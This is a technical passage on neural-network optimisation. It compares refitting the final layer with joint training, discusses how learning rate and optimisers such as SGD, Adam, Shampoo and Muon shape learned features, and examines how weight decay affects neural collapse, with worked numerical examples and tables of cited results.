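The peaks experiment used a learning rate of 0.0001, which is 32 to 55 times lower than the image networks' best rates for joint training and 3 to 22 times lower than their best rates for NGD. The best rate for peaks may be different, since the image networks used other nonlinearities and smaller batches. But if the pattern carries over, 0.0001 disadvantaged joint training more than NGD.

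In a similar comparison of Adam with slimTrain, the refitting method with a memory of recent batches, the better method depended on the learning rate. Newman and colleagues trained a network to predict 72 measurements of a chemical's concentration from 55 coefficients of a differential equation. With batches of five examples and Adam's recommended rate of 0.001, the validation loss after 20 epochs was 41 for slimTrain and 1,338 for Adam. At a rate of 0.1, it was 23 for slimTrain and 8.7 for Adam. With batches of ten and each method at its best rate, the loss was 5.3 for slimTrain and 10.7 for Adam.

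The learning rate can also affect smoothness directly. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature h, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh. The distance shrinks only if ηh is below 2, so with a high learning rate, gradient descent can settle only where the curvature is low. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues, 2023) proved that this limits the learned function. If a network with one hidden ReLU layer fits its training data exactly under the squared loss, a weighted total of how sharply its function bends is at most 1/η − ½. This limit is 9,999.5 for η = 0.0001 and 199.5 for η = 0.005. In the paper's example with two-dimensional inputs, higher learning rates gave visibly smoother functions.

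The theorem does not cover Adam or deep tanh networks. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, provide evidence closer to the peaks experiment. They measured geometric complexity, which is the squared slopes of the logits with respect to the input, averaged over the training examples. When they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain SGD, higher learning rates gave lower complexity and higher test accuracy, although every network fitted the training set. With Adam, they ran each of five rates from 0.0001 to 0.0005 three times. Higher rates again lowered the complexity for most of training, though Dherin and colleagues describe their Adam results as less clear overall.

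The peaks experiment used the lowest of those five rates, so the low rate could explain some of the roughness under joint training. It cannot explain all of it, because NGD used the same rate for the hidden layers and its functions were smooth.

### Plotted detail that affects no prediction

With five classes, the predictions depend on at most four independent directions in feature space. This network's feature space has six dimensions, so at least two independent directions have no effect on the predictions. If we split each unit's axis into a part that affects the predictions and a part that does not, the parts with no effect make up at least a third of the total squared length. The six plots do not separate these parts from the ones that affect the predictions.

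Sharp edges in individual functions can cancel in the logits. Suppose that s(x) jumps from 0 to 1 at some boundary and that two of the functions are

Φ_1 = x + s(x) and Φ_2 = x − s(x)

Both plots show a jump. If the final layer uses only the sum of the two functions, the score is 2x, which has no jump. The basis would then look rough in the plots even though the classifier's output is smooth.

Some of the sharp detail in the peaks plots must reach the predictions despite such cancellation, because the outlines of the functions also appear in the probability maps from joint training. Plotting the logits, after subtracting their average at each point, would show how much. It would also remove the effect of remixing, which can make individual functions look rougher or smoother.

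### Sharp functions or large coefficients

A classifier can make a sharp boundary with either a steep basis function or a large coefficient, because the slope of the logits is the product of W and the slopes of the basis functions. The table compares two classifiers, each with one input x between 0 and 1, one tanh unit and a class boundary at x = ½. The last two columns give the probability of the class on the right.

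| Basis function | Coefficient | Slope of the score at the boundary | Probability at x = 0.6 | Probability at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(20(x − ½)) | 1 | 20 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| tanh(x − ½) | 20 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.9999 |

The steep function looks like a step, and the smooth one is almost a straight line. Yet the classifier with the smooth function makes more confident predictions, because its score keeps growing with distance from the boundary while the steep function levels off.

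NGD's plots also show smooth functions with sharp probability maps, probably because its coefficients are larger. That would mean W, rather than the functions, produces some of the sharpness. This explanation is an inference, because Patel and colleagues do not report the coefficients.

The inference is plausible given how each method updates W. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so at 10⁻⁴ a coefficient needs about 100,000 steps to grow by 10. NGD can change W much faster. While W is too small, joint training can lower the loss by enlarging the features instead. A tanh unit's outputs stay between −1 and 1, so training can enlarge them only by pushing them towards those limits, which turns a gradual slope into a step. Refitting removes this pressure, because at the best W the gradient no longer rescales the features.

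If this account is right, Patel and colleagues are correct that refitting smooths the functions, but the exact fit matters less than how fast W can grow. Joint training should then also give smooth functions if W has a higher learning rate than the hidden layers.

Patel and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that smoother functions might make a network more robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input chosen to alter the prediction. The example in the table shows that smooth basis functions don't guarantee robustness. Both classifiers change their prediction at x = ½, so an attacker has to move any given input equally far to fool either one. Robustness depends on where the predicted boundaries lie, and NGD may have an advantage there because joint training left misclassified areas that could lie close to correctly classified points. Ruan and colleagues later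 compared the robustness of features learned by two optimisers, Muon and Adam.

### An ellipse and a fitted surface

Newman and colleagues give another two-dimensional example in their paper on GNvpro, a method that combines refitting with Gauss–Newton steps. The task is to decide whether a point lies inside an ellipse. The network has two hidden layers of four tanh units and a third with two, so it maps each point to two features. The final layer separates the classes with a straight line in the plane of these features.

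They trained the network with and without refitting, using the same Gauss–Newton method and a penalty on the weights in both cases. They plotted the training points and the separating line in the feature plane at several stages of training, rather than plotting the functions over the input square. With refitting, the line was always fitted to the current positions of the points, and the two classes moved apart quickly. Without it, training was slower and produced a less accurate classifier.

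This comparison avoids the learning-rate problem, because the method sets the length of each step according to whether the previous step reduced the loss as predicted. But it includes only one run of each method. It also doesn't show whether the functions are smooth, because a plot of the feature plane shows where each training point ends up but not how abruptly the features change between neighbouring points. The baseline may be unusually weak too, since Gauss–Newton without refitting also did badly on CIFAR-10.

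Newman and colleagues returned to the peaks function in the *slimTrain* paper, where the task was to predict its height rather than a class. All the networks refitted W, and one set of runs varied the penalty on it. With a penalty strength of 1, the fitted surface was smoother than the true one and did not reach its extremes. With 10⁻³, it was close to the true surface. With 10⁻¹⁰ and no memory of earlier batches, W overfitted each batch of five points, and the surface missed the smaller peaks. Smoothness therefore depended on the penalty even with refitting. The surface is the network's output, so its smoothness does not show how smooth the individual basis functions were.

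### A replication that would settle the matter

The peaks network has only a few hundred weights, so running it hundreds of times should take little compute. Since the classes come from a formula, someone replicating the experiment can also check the prediction at every grid point instead of relying on a small validation sample. Patel and colleagues do not list the values that separate their classes, but *Layerwise goal-oriented adaptivity for neural ODEs* (2026) gives −2.2, 0.55, 1.75 and 3.2, which a replication could use.

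The study should run both methods from the same random hidden weights, with at least as many seeds as the original 16. Both could start with W fitted to the initial features, as Newman and colleagues did in their GNvpro experiments, so that neither begins with an advantage. Each method needs its own tuned learning rate, and results across the range from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² would show whether roughness depends on the rate. The study should compare the methods at the same training loss, because networks with equal accuracy can differ greatly in confidence, and therefore in the size of W.

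Two further tests would separate the possible causes. Joint training with a higher learning rate for W would test whether the functions are rough because the coefficients learn slowly. Refitting W once after ordinary joint training, with the hidden layers frozen, would test whether the lower validation accuracy comes from the functions or the coefficients. A proximal refit like that of Galashov and colleagues is another option. They found that it worked best when W started at zero, so the study should check whether the starting value matters here.

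The study also needs a measure of smoothness that does not depend on scale. Geometric complexity by itself will not do, because doubling W multiplies it by four without moving any boundary. Dividing the mean squared slope of a function by its variance solves this:

R(Φ_j) = mean of ‖∇Φ_j‖² / variance of Φ_j

Multiplying Φ_j by a constant changes both parts equally. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, R is 29.6 for the steep function in the earlier table and 11.3 for the smooth one. The mean squared slope is, up to a constant factor, the Dirichlet energy, on which *Why neural networks find simple solutions* also bases its measure. For networks with many inputs, *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) estimates this energy at the training points, because integrating over the whole input space is infeasible. In two dimensions, it can be computed almost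 exactly on a fine grid.

R still changes when a remix combines different functions, but the sum of the diagonal entries of C⁻¹G is the same for every invertible remix. Here C is the covariance matrix of the six functions over the square, and G has entries G_jk = mean of ∇Φ_j·∇Φ_k. This sum can be computed only if the functions are independent, so that C is invertible, and it includes directions that the final layer ignores. A replication should therefore also report the mean squared slope of the centred logits divided by their total variance, and the singular values of W after subtracting its average row.

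| Result at equal training loss | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| NGD's functions are smoother at every learning rate, by all the measures | Refitting itself produces a smoother basis |
| The difference disappears when each method uses its tuned rate | The shared learning rate caused it |
| Individual functions differ, but the centred logits are equally smooth | The sharpness moved into W or lay in ignored directions |
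| A higher rate for W alone makes joint training's functions smooth | Slow growth of the coefficients caused the roughness |
| Refitting W at the end removes the gap in validation accuracy | The coefficients, not the functions, caused the gap |

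## How SGD, Adam, Shampoo and Muon change learned features

In the peaks experiment, both methods used Adam to update the hidden layers and differed only in how they treated W. The choice of optimiser for the hidden layers can also change the result, because different optimisers take different paths from the same starting weights and may reach different solutions among the many that fit the data.

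For example, suppose a two-by-two matrix A has diagonal entries a₁ and a₂, the score is 10a₁ + a₂, and the target is 11. The gradient is always a multiple of a matrix with singular values 10 and 1, so gradient descent moves ten times further along the first direction than along the second, while Muon moves equally far along both. Starting from zero, gradient descent fits the target at a₁ = 1.089 and a₂ = 0.109. Muon fits it at a₁ = a₂ = 1, for example after ten steps with a learning rate of 0.1.

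Both solutions have zero loss, but the second direction contributes 0.11 to the score under gradient descent and 1 under Muon. If a new input lacks the feature behind the first direction, the Muon solution keeps about nine times as much signal as the gradient descent solution. This extra signal is helpful if the second feature also predicts the label outside the training set, but harmful if the correlation was a coincidence.

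Updates in real networks differ in the same way. *What Really Matters in Matrix-Whitening Optimizers?* (2025) reports the ratio of an update's largest singular value to its average singular value. The ratio was close to 1 for Muon, between 2 and 3 for Shampoo-family methods, and about 12 for Adam. Adam's steps depend on how the directions line up with individual weights.

### Corrupted inputs and new tasks

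Ruan and colleagues tested whether these differences affect the learned features. They trained two image classifiers on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs and the small vision transformer ViT-S for 300. They also trained two GPT-2-style language models on web text, with 124 and 354 million parameters. They gave every optimiser the same training budget and tuned each one's learning rate separately. The method they call Adam is AdamW.

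Muon updated only the hidden weight matrices. In the transformers, AdamW updated the final layer, W, in both the Muon and Adam runs, so the comparison between them is mainly about how the hidden layers changed.

They tested robustness on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five strengths. They tested transfer by freezing the hidden layers and training a new linear classifier on other image collections. The table gives accuracies averaged over three runs and includes two of the four transfer tasks.

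| Network and test | Adam | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, corrupted images | 28.5% | 31.9% | 32.2% |
| ResNet-18, flower species | 82.8% | 84.8% | 85.8% |
| ResNet-18, car models | 49.2% | 52.5% | 53.0% |
| ViT-S, corrupted images | 54.1% | 49.2% | 55.8% |
| ViT-S, flower species | 84.6% | 84.7% | 86.0% |
| ViT-S, car models | 44.8% | 40.4% | 46.4% |

Muon had the highest average in every row, though its lead over SGD on the ResNet-18 was small, and SGD did slightly better on blur and digital artefacts. The order of Adam and SGD reversed between the two architectures.

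For the language models, Ruan and colleagues added typing errors to the text and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token. Muon reduced it from 39.7 to 37.9 in the smaller model and from 33.6 to 31.9 in the larger one, which they trained only once per optimiser. They then trained the models further with Adam on three sets of instructions, and the models that had started with Muon again had lower perplexity. On one of those sets, the Muon models averaged 45.8 and the others 51.9, but the standard deviations were about 6, so the difference is uncertain.

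A classifier that is more accurate on all images will also be more accurate on corrupted ones, so accuracy on corrupted images measures general accuracy as well as robustness. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (Stupariu and Manolache, 2026) reports accuracy on both clean and corrupted data for three networks that classify 3D shapes from sets of points. Replacing Adam with Muon raised accuracy on clean shapes by 5.2, 2.7 and 2.0 percentage points, and on corrupted shapes by 4.4, 3.0 and 2.6. Most of the gain on corrupted shapes was therefore a general gain in accuracy.

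The transfer results come closer to testing the basis itself. The best accuracy an unpenalised linear classifier can reach depends only on the span of the features, so a real difference in that accuracy means the spans differ. However, Ruan and colleagues trained each new classifier with 100 epochs of SGD, which may not reach that best accuracy. SGD fits a linear layer faster when the features vary by similar amounts in every direction, so some of Muon's advantage could come from features that are easier to fit.

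### Margins and effective rank

Ruan and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the output of each transformer layer and measured the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. Muon had the largest margin at most layers. At the last layer of ViT-S, the average margins were 3.29 for Muon, 3.13 for Adam and 2.74 for SGD. The 5 per cent difference between Muon and Adam is weak evidence, because multiplying all of Adam's logits by 1.05 would produce it without changing any predictions.

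Their measure of effective rank starts from the singular values σ_i of the matrix of feature vectors. With q_i = σ_i² / Σ_j σ_j², it is

exp(−Σ_i q_i log q_i)

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while singular values of 10 and 1 give 1.06. Averaged over the 12 layers, the results were:

| Network | Adam | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 1.86 | 3.39 | 6.88 |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 11.12 | – | 16.00 |

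In the larger language model, the gap was only 28.3 to 29.7. For ViT-S, the search also chose each optimiser's weight decay, which might explain part of the difference. Weight decay cannot explain the difference for GPT-2, because the language models used none.

Stupariu and Manolache found an effect in the same direction in their three networks. In EGNN, the last layer's features had about twice the effective rank under Muon. They did not claim that this caused the better accuracy. Muon's average result was no better than Adam's on one molecular data set and worse on another.

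The ViT-S results also suggest that features with a higher effective rank aren't always more useful. SGD's features had a higher average rank than Adam's, but they transferred worse to three of the four new tasks, and SGD's accuracy on corrupted images was about five points lower.

### A theorem about one linear layer

Ruan and colleagues support their measurements with a theorem about a classifier that has no hidden layers. The classes form m blocks of n classes each, just as breeds might be grouped into dogs and cats. Each class has one input vector, with an entry of size a shared across its block and an entry of size b unique to the class, where b is at least a. Training starts with all weights at zero and uses infinitely small steps without momentum.

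By symmetry, two numbers then describe the centred logits throughout training. One, u, measures how far apart the classes within a block are, and the other, v, how far apart the blocks are. The ratio v/u is constant for two of the optimisers:

Muon: v/u = √(1 + a²n/b²)
Adam: v/u = 1 + an/b

Adam's ratio is always larger, so Adam relies more on the difference between blocks. A class's closest rival is in its own block, so the margin equals u. For a given loss, a larger ratio means a smaller u and makes the singular values of the logits less equal.

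With ten blocks of ten classes and a = b, the ratio is 3.3 for Muon and 11 for Adam. When the loss reaches 0.1, the margin is 5.74 for Muon and 4.55 for Adam. The effective rank of the logits is 53.8 for Muon and 14.1 for Adam, out of a possible 99. Gradient descent's ratio changes during training, but for large m and n it stays above Muon's until the loss is extremely small.

The theorem compares the optimizers at equal loss, so its result can't be explained by Muon having trained further. The experiments compared them at equal training budget, so there Muon may have trained further. The theorem also applies Muon to the weights that produce the logits from fixed inputs, while in the experiments Muon updated only hidden weight matrices. The theorem shows how even steps can produce a more even representation, but the results in the hidden layers do not follow from it.

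### When a digit and a pixel both predict the label

Taking even steps also changes the order in which a network learns. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) explain this in *To Use or not to Use Muon* with a two-layer linear network. The relation between inputs and targets splits into independent components, each with a strength s. To learn a component, the network must grow one factor in each layer until their product equals s.

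Under gradient descent, each factor grows at a rate equal to the other factor times the remaining error. If both start near zero, growth is slow at first and then exponential, and strong components grow much faster. Spectral GD, a simplified Muon with exact singular values and no momentum, grows both factors at a constant speed. They reach their target in about √s time, where s is the component's strength, so weak components finish first. The table gives the time each component takes to reach half its strength when both factors start at 0.01.

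| Update rule | Strong component, s = 10 | Weak component, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.58 | 4.61 |
| Spectral GD | 2.23 | 0.70 |

The rows use different units of time, but the order is reversed. At time 1, gradient descent has learned almost all of the strong component and less than a thousandth of the weak one, so the network is close to the best rank-one solution. This tendency to pass through simple solutions before complex ones is called simplicity bias. Spectral GD learns both components from the start.

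To see whether a nonlinear network behaves similarly, Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each handwritten digit in MNIST. The pixel's position depended on the label, so a small convolutional network could reach a low training loss by using either the digit or the pixel. They then tested the network on digits without the pixel and on digits with the pixel in a different digit's position.

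The Muon network used both the digit's shape and the pixel from early in training, while the SGD network relied on the shape for much longer before it began to use the pixel. On the conflicting images, the SGD network's final answers matched the digit more often than the pixel, and the Muon network's matched the pixel more often. Both networks were trained on the same images, so the optimiser determined which feature dominated.

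The result also depends on the data. As Dragutinović and colleagues made the pixel brighter, SGD lost its advantage on plain digits and Muon did better. A bright pixel is the stronger feature, so SGD learns it first, while Muon still learns the digit alongside it. Researchers had earlier argued that simplicity bias makes SGD worse when the training data contain spurious features, which predict the training labels but not the labels elsewhere. This experiment shows that simplicity bias can help or hurt SGD, depending on whether the spurious feature is the stronger one.

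The comparison across brightness levels used each network's best accuracy on plain digits at any point in training. A developer who did not know about the pixel would have no test set of plain digits, so they could not tell when to stop training to get that accuracy.

### Tasks in which even learning fails

In the pixel experiment, the network could rely on either of two features. Dragutinović and colleagues also designed tasks in which one shared rule explains all the data, but a network can memorise the cases separately.

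One task has seven input sources and seven output channels. Each source encodes the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and the correct answer depends only on the number. All sources pass through a shared linear layer of 64 × 64 weights. The network is trained on only 14 of the 49 source-channel combinations. With SGD, the network also gave correct answers on the other 35, and the shared layer had a rank of about 4, the minimum the task needs. With Spectral GD, the network fitted the training combinations perfectly but failed on the others, and the shared layer had a much higher effective rank.

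The other task uses a two-layer transformer and the full version of Muon. The transformer predicts the next number in sequences that go around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of fixed size. It was trained on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3 and tested on steps of −2. The network trained with SGD predicted these new sequences nearly as well as those with step 2, but the one trained with Muon did badly. Training the weights in a planned order improved Muon's result, but showing the training data in a planned order did not.

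The researchers designed these small tasks to have a shared rule that the training data only partly cover. The results show that higher effective rank can accompany worse generalisation, but not how often this happens in large networks. SGD is often not a practical alternative for large networks, and Ruan and colleagues left it out of their language experiments because it does not train language models effectively.

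### Large steps and sparse features

The learning rate can change features even when the update rule stays the same. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2023) studies the common practice of starting with a high rate and lowering it later. During the first phase, the training loss stops falling because each step is long enough to jump across a valley in the loss. Yet the longer this phase lasts, the better the network does on new data.

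They proposed that the benefit comes from the noise of random batches. This noise stays strong while the loss is high, and it tends to reduce the network's sensitivity to its own weights. In a ReLU layer, that sensitivity can fall if each unit is active on fewer examples. Units that aren't needed to fit the data then become inactive, and others become copies of each other.

To measure this, Andriushchenko and colleagues counted the share of units active on a typical example, treating units with a correlation of at least 0.95 as a single unit. The share in the last block of a deep convolutional network was typically 50 to 60 per cent with small steps and 10 to 20 per cent with large ones. Test error on CIFAR-100 was about 60 per cent with small steps and 35 per cent with large ones. The researchers used no weight decay, so it cannot explain the sparsity, but they did not determine whether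 sparse features caused the lower error.

Step size also affects sharpness, the curvature of the loss around the solution. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists this effect among the results on which a theory could build. Sharpness alone does not explain the gains from Muon, though. In Stupariu and Manolache's networks, the Muon solutions were more accurate than the Adam solutions, but their highest curvature was 5 to 22 times as large.

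*Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (Kumar, 2026) found that features can also improve without batch noise after the loss stops falling. Muon's steps do not get shorter as the gradient shrinks, so near a minimum the weights jump back and forth across it. Kumar trained small "student" networks to imitate a "teacher" network that depended on a few directions in the input. For thousands of steps the loss alternated between two levels, while in many runs the directions the student depended on moved closer to the teacher's.

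The output coefficients were fixed in these runs. Kumar tested whether the learned directions were useful by restricting the hidden weights to the student's own leading directions and refitting the coefficients. In the six clearest cases, this reduced the loss by a factor of about 5 to 11. Features can therefore improve while the training loss stays flat. The effect was fragile in deeper networks, where momentum or the approximation that Muon normally uses could disrupt it.

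### Shampoo and forgetting

Shampoo, an optimiser related to Muon, gave a different result for effective rank. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should choose optimisers for the kind of solution they produce as well as for speed. One of their examples is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on a new task.

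Pascanu and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with its pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. They compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, starting from the same weights and tuning each optimizer's settings separately. They used the test error to decide when to stop training on each version. After training on all three versions, Shampoo had the best accuracy across them, averaged over ten runs, which the researchers attribute to less forgetting. In the network with 100 hidden units, the features also had a lower effective rank under Shampoo than under SGD or AdamW.

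Pascanu and colleagues' explanation is that a gradient treats each weight separately, so if changing either of two weights would remove an error, gradient descent changes both, overshoots, and has to correct the overshoot later. They suggest that these wasted movements push the features into directions the task does not need. Shampoo accounts for how the gradients of different weights vary together, which should reduce the waste and leave more room for later tasks.

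In another test, a network trained on the digits 0 and 1 for one epoch, then on 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam, it ended with high accuracy only on the last pair, even at lower learning rates, while with Shampoo it also kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. The features of different classes pointed in more similar directions under Adam than under Shampoo.

These experiments support the claim that the optimiser affects forgetting, but they do not show that low effective rank is the reason. In *Muon Can Outperform Dedicated Continual Learning Methods* (2026), a pretrained model learned several tasks through small low-rank additions to its weights. Muon spread each update over about 7.0 effective directions, compared with 1.4 to 1.8 for AdamW, and still matched or beat two methods designed to prevent forgetting. *When Muon Meets Task Interference* (2026) instead explains such results by Muon's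 limit on how far an update can stretch any input to a layer, which limits how much the model's behaviour on old tasks can change.

Neither account holds in every case. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) compared Muon and Adam on models first trained with Adam. Updating all the weights with Muon caused more forgetting than updating them with Adam, but restricting Muon to low-rank additions reduced the forgetting. How much a network forgets therefore depends on its earlier training and on which weights are trained, as well as on the optimiser.

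### Why effective rank rises in one study and falls in another

Muon raised effective rank relative to Adam in experiments by Ruan and colleagues, while Shampoo lowered it relative to AdamW in experiments by Pascanu and colleagues. The two studies differ in almost every other respect.

| | Ruan and colleagues | Pascanu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Muon | Shampoo |
| Task | One large data set | Three versions of MNIST in turn |
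| Outputs | 1,000 classes or about 50,000 tokens | 10 classes |
| Network | Transformers with 12 or 24 blocks | One hidden layer of 100 units |
| End of training | Fixed budget | Test error on each task |
| Spectrum | Feature vectors as they are | Covariance of the features |

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) describes Muon and Shampoo as closely related because both reduce the dominance of large singular directions. Shampoo-type updates have less even singular values than Muon's but more even ones than Adam's. *Muonᵖ* (2026) tested updates that keep part of the imbalance between singular values, and the weight matrices ended with a lower effective rank than under Muon. These results suggest that Shampoo's rank should fall between Adam's and Muon's, but Pascanu and colleagues found it below AdamW's, so the difference between Muon and Shampoo is unlikely to fully explain their finding.

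The small number of classes does not explain the reversal either. With ten classes, at most nine of the 100 feature directions affect the predictions, so an optimiser could lower the rank without losing accuracy. But Spectral GD raised the rank on the task with seven sources, which needed only four directions.

The stopping rule is a more likely explanation. If Shampoo reaches its lowest test error in fewer steps, its features have had less time to spread into unnecessary directions. Pascanu and colleagues also trained on three tasks in turn, so some directions under SGD and AdamW may be left over from earlier tasks. Ruan and colleagues ran every optimiser for its full budget on a single task.

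The measurements could also disagree about the same features. A covariance matrix describes variation around the average feature vector, whereas the formula of Ruan and colleagues does not subtract that average. Suppose network A gives four inputs the features (10, 1, 0), (10, −1, 0), (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1), while network B gives them (3, 0, 0), (−3, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0). Applying the formula with and without the average gives opposite rankings:

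| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Average included | 1.06 | 1.38 |
| Average subtracted | 2.00 | 1.38 |

The large shared component in network A makes all its feature vectors point in nearly the same direction. Pascanu and colleagues saw a milder form of this in the test with pairs of digits, where the features of different classes were more alike under Adam than under Shampoo. A large shared component could also contribute to the very low rank of 1.86 that Ruan and colleagues measured for Adam in ViT-S. If so, Adam's features could have a low rank by one measure and a high rank by the other.

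No published comparison separates these possibilities. The most informative test would be to train the small MNIST network with all four optimisers and record both versions of effective rank after each task, both at equal training loss and after an equal number of steps. If Shampoo's rank is lower only under the original stopping rule, the length of training explains the disagreement. If the order of the optimisers changes when the average is subtracted, the two studies may not disagree.

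## Weight decay and the collapse of features onto classes

Effective rank measures how many directions the features fill, but not where each class lies among them. Late in training, many classifiers settle into one particular arrangement, known as neural collapse. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described it after training 480 networks on seven sets of images. They kept training after the networks had almost stopped making mistakes on the training examples, and saw four changes:

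1. All training examples of a class got nearly the same feature vector, the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from their overall average, approached equal lengths and equal angles to each other.
3. Each row of W turned towards the mean of its own class.
4. The network came to choose the class whose mean was nearest to the feature vector.

The second property is that the cosine of the angle between any two class means is −1/(K − 1), the lowest value that all pairs can share. With three classes the cosine is −½, so the means are 120 degrees apart and form an equilateral triangle. Two basis functions are enough to draw it. The last two columns show the same triangle turned by 30 degrees.

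| Class | Φ_1 | Φ_2 | Φ_1, turned | Φ_2, turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | −1 |

If each row of W is four times the mean of its class, every training example gets a logit of 4 for the correct class and −2 for the others. The correct class then has a probability of 0.995.

### What the functions encode after collapse

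On the training data, each basis function now takes only one value per class, so it encodes little besides the label. Two training photographs of cats give the same output, whatever the animals' colour or pose.

The table also shows how little we can learn from a single unit. In the first version, Φ_1 separates class A from the other two. In the turned version, it separates A from B and is zero on C. Both versions make the same predictions, so the way one unit groups the classes may only reflect how the triangle happens to be turned.

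ReLU units limit the possible rotations because their outputs cannot be negative. Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, proved a version of collapse for networks with one hidden ReLU layer. They assume that inputs of the same class have a positive dot product and inputs of different classes a negative one, and that training starts from very small weights and takes infinitely small steps. The features of each class then end up pointing in one direction, though their lengths may differ, and the directions of different classes are perpendicular. Since no feature is negative, perpendicular directions mean that each active unit responds to only one class.

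Larger networks don't reach this state. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 ReLU units under the squared loss. They counted the last-layer units that were dead for a class, meaning units that output zero on every example of that class. By the end of training, 24 to 29 per cent of the units were dead for a typical class on three ten-class data sets, and 56 per cent on CIFAR-100. Collapse makes units more selective, but these figures imply that the average unit on the ten-class sets was still active for about seven classes.

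### Coupled and decoupled decay

The loss does not directly penalize differences along feature directions that the final layer ignores, so examples of the same class can still differ there after the network fits its data. Weight decay shrinks the hidden weights that produce these differences, which is one reason to expect it to promote collapse. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, prove that collapse can come long after the network has fitted the training set, depending on the strength of the weight decay.

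There are two ways to apply weight decay. Coupled decay adds λA to the gradient before the optimiser processes it:

G ← G + λA

Decoupled decay, which AdamW uses, leaves the gradient alone and multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step.

Coupled and decoupled weight decay are identical for gradient descent without momentum. They differ greatly under Adam, which divides each entry of the gradient by its typical size. Suppose a weight is 0.1, the learning rate is 0.001, λ is 0.0005, and the loss gradient has almost vanished. With coupled decay, the gradient is about 0.00005, but Adam rescales it into a step of about 0.001, so the weight can reach zero in about 100 steps. With decoupled decay, the weight loses only one part in two million at each step. The same λ can therefore produce strong decay in Adam and almost none in AdamW.

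### Six optimisers and about 3,900 runs

In February 2026, Zhao and colleagues reported the largest test of how these choices affect collapse. They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet9 and VGG9, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used SGD, Adam and Signum (which updates weights using only the sign of the averaged gradient), each with coupled and with decoupled decay. For every combination of these, they tried three learning rates, six momentum values and six decay strengths. They analysed only the roughly 2,500 of the 3,888 runs that reached at least 99 per cent training accuracy.

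The table gives their final measurements for ResNet9 on Fashion-MNIST, with settings based on those of Papyan and colleagues. In every column, zero would mean perfect collapse. SGDW is SGD with decoupled weight decay.

| Optimiser | Variation within classes | Class means' distance from a simplex | Mismatch between W and class means | Sum of W's rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.0002 |
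| SGDW | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Adam | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| AdamW | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 5.33 |

The first three columns correspond to the first three properties of collapse. Zhao and colleagues left out the fourth because it held whenever training accuracy approached 100 per cent. The last column is their own measure, the length of the vector sum of the rows of W. In a fully collapsed network this sum is zero, because the rows of W are proportional to the centred class means, which sum to zero.

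They also trained ResNet9 on MNIST with both kinds of decay in a single optimiser, keeping the total λ at 0.0005 and moving it gradually from decoupled to coupled. As the coupled share grew, the sum of the rows, the arrangement of the class means and their match with W all moved smoothly closer to collapse. Validation accuracy hardly changed, although Papyan and colleagues had listed better generalisation among the benefits of collapse.

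Zhao and colleagues conclude that AdamW does not lead to neural collapse and that adaptive optimisers need coupled weight decay to reach it. They found the same pattern with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. On Fashion-MNIST, training with AdamW for 2,000 epochs instead of 200 barely changed the last two measures.

### Why the optimiser changes the sum of W's rows

Plain gradient steps don't change the sum of W's rows, because the prediction errors sum to zero over the classes, and momentum that starts at zero doesn't change it either. Under SGDW, each step therefore only multiplies the sum by 1 − ηλ. Assuming the original set-up's learning rate (η = 0.0679) and decay (λ = 0.0005), the sum should shrink by about 69 per cent over the 200 epochs. The measured decrease was 68.9 per cent.

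Coupled decay also passes through the momentum. With momentum of 0.9, every gradient contributes about ten times its size in total, and so does the decay term. This explains why the sum fell almost to zero under SGD but not under SGDW. It also helps explain SGDW's weak results in the other columns, since its decay was effectively ten times weaker.

Taking signs destroys the balance between the rows. With ten classes and equal predicted probabilities, the errors for one example are −0.9 for the correct class and 0.1 for each of the others, which sum to zero. Their signs are one −1 and nine +1s, which sum to 8. A sign-based step therefore changes the sum of the rows, while a plain gradient step would not.

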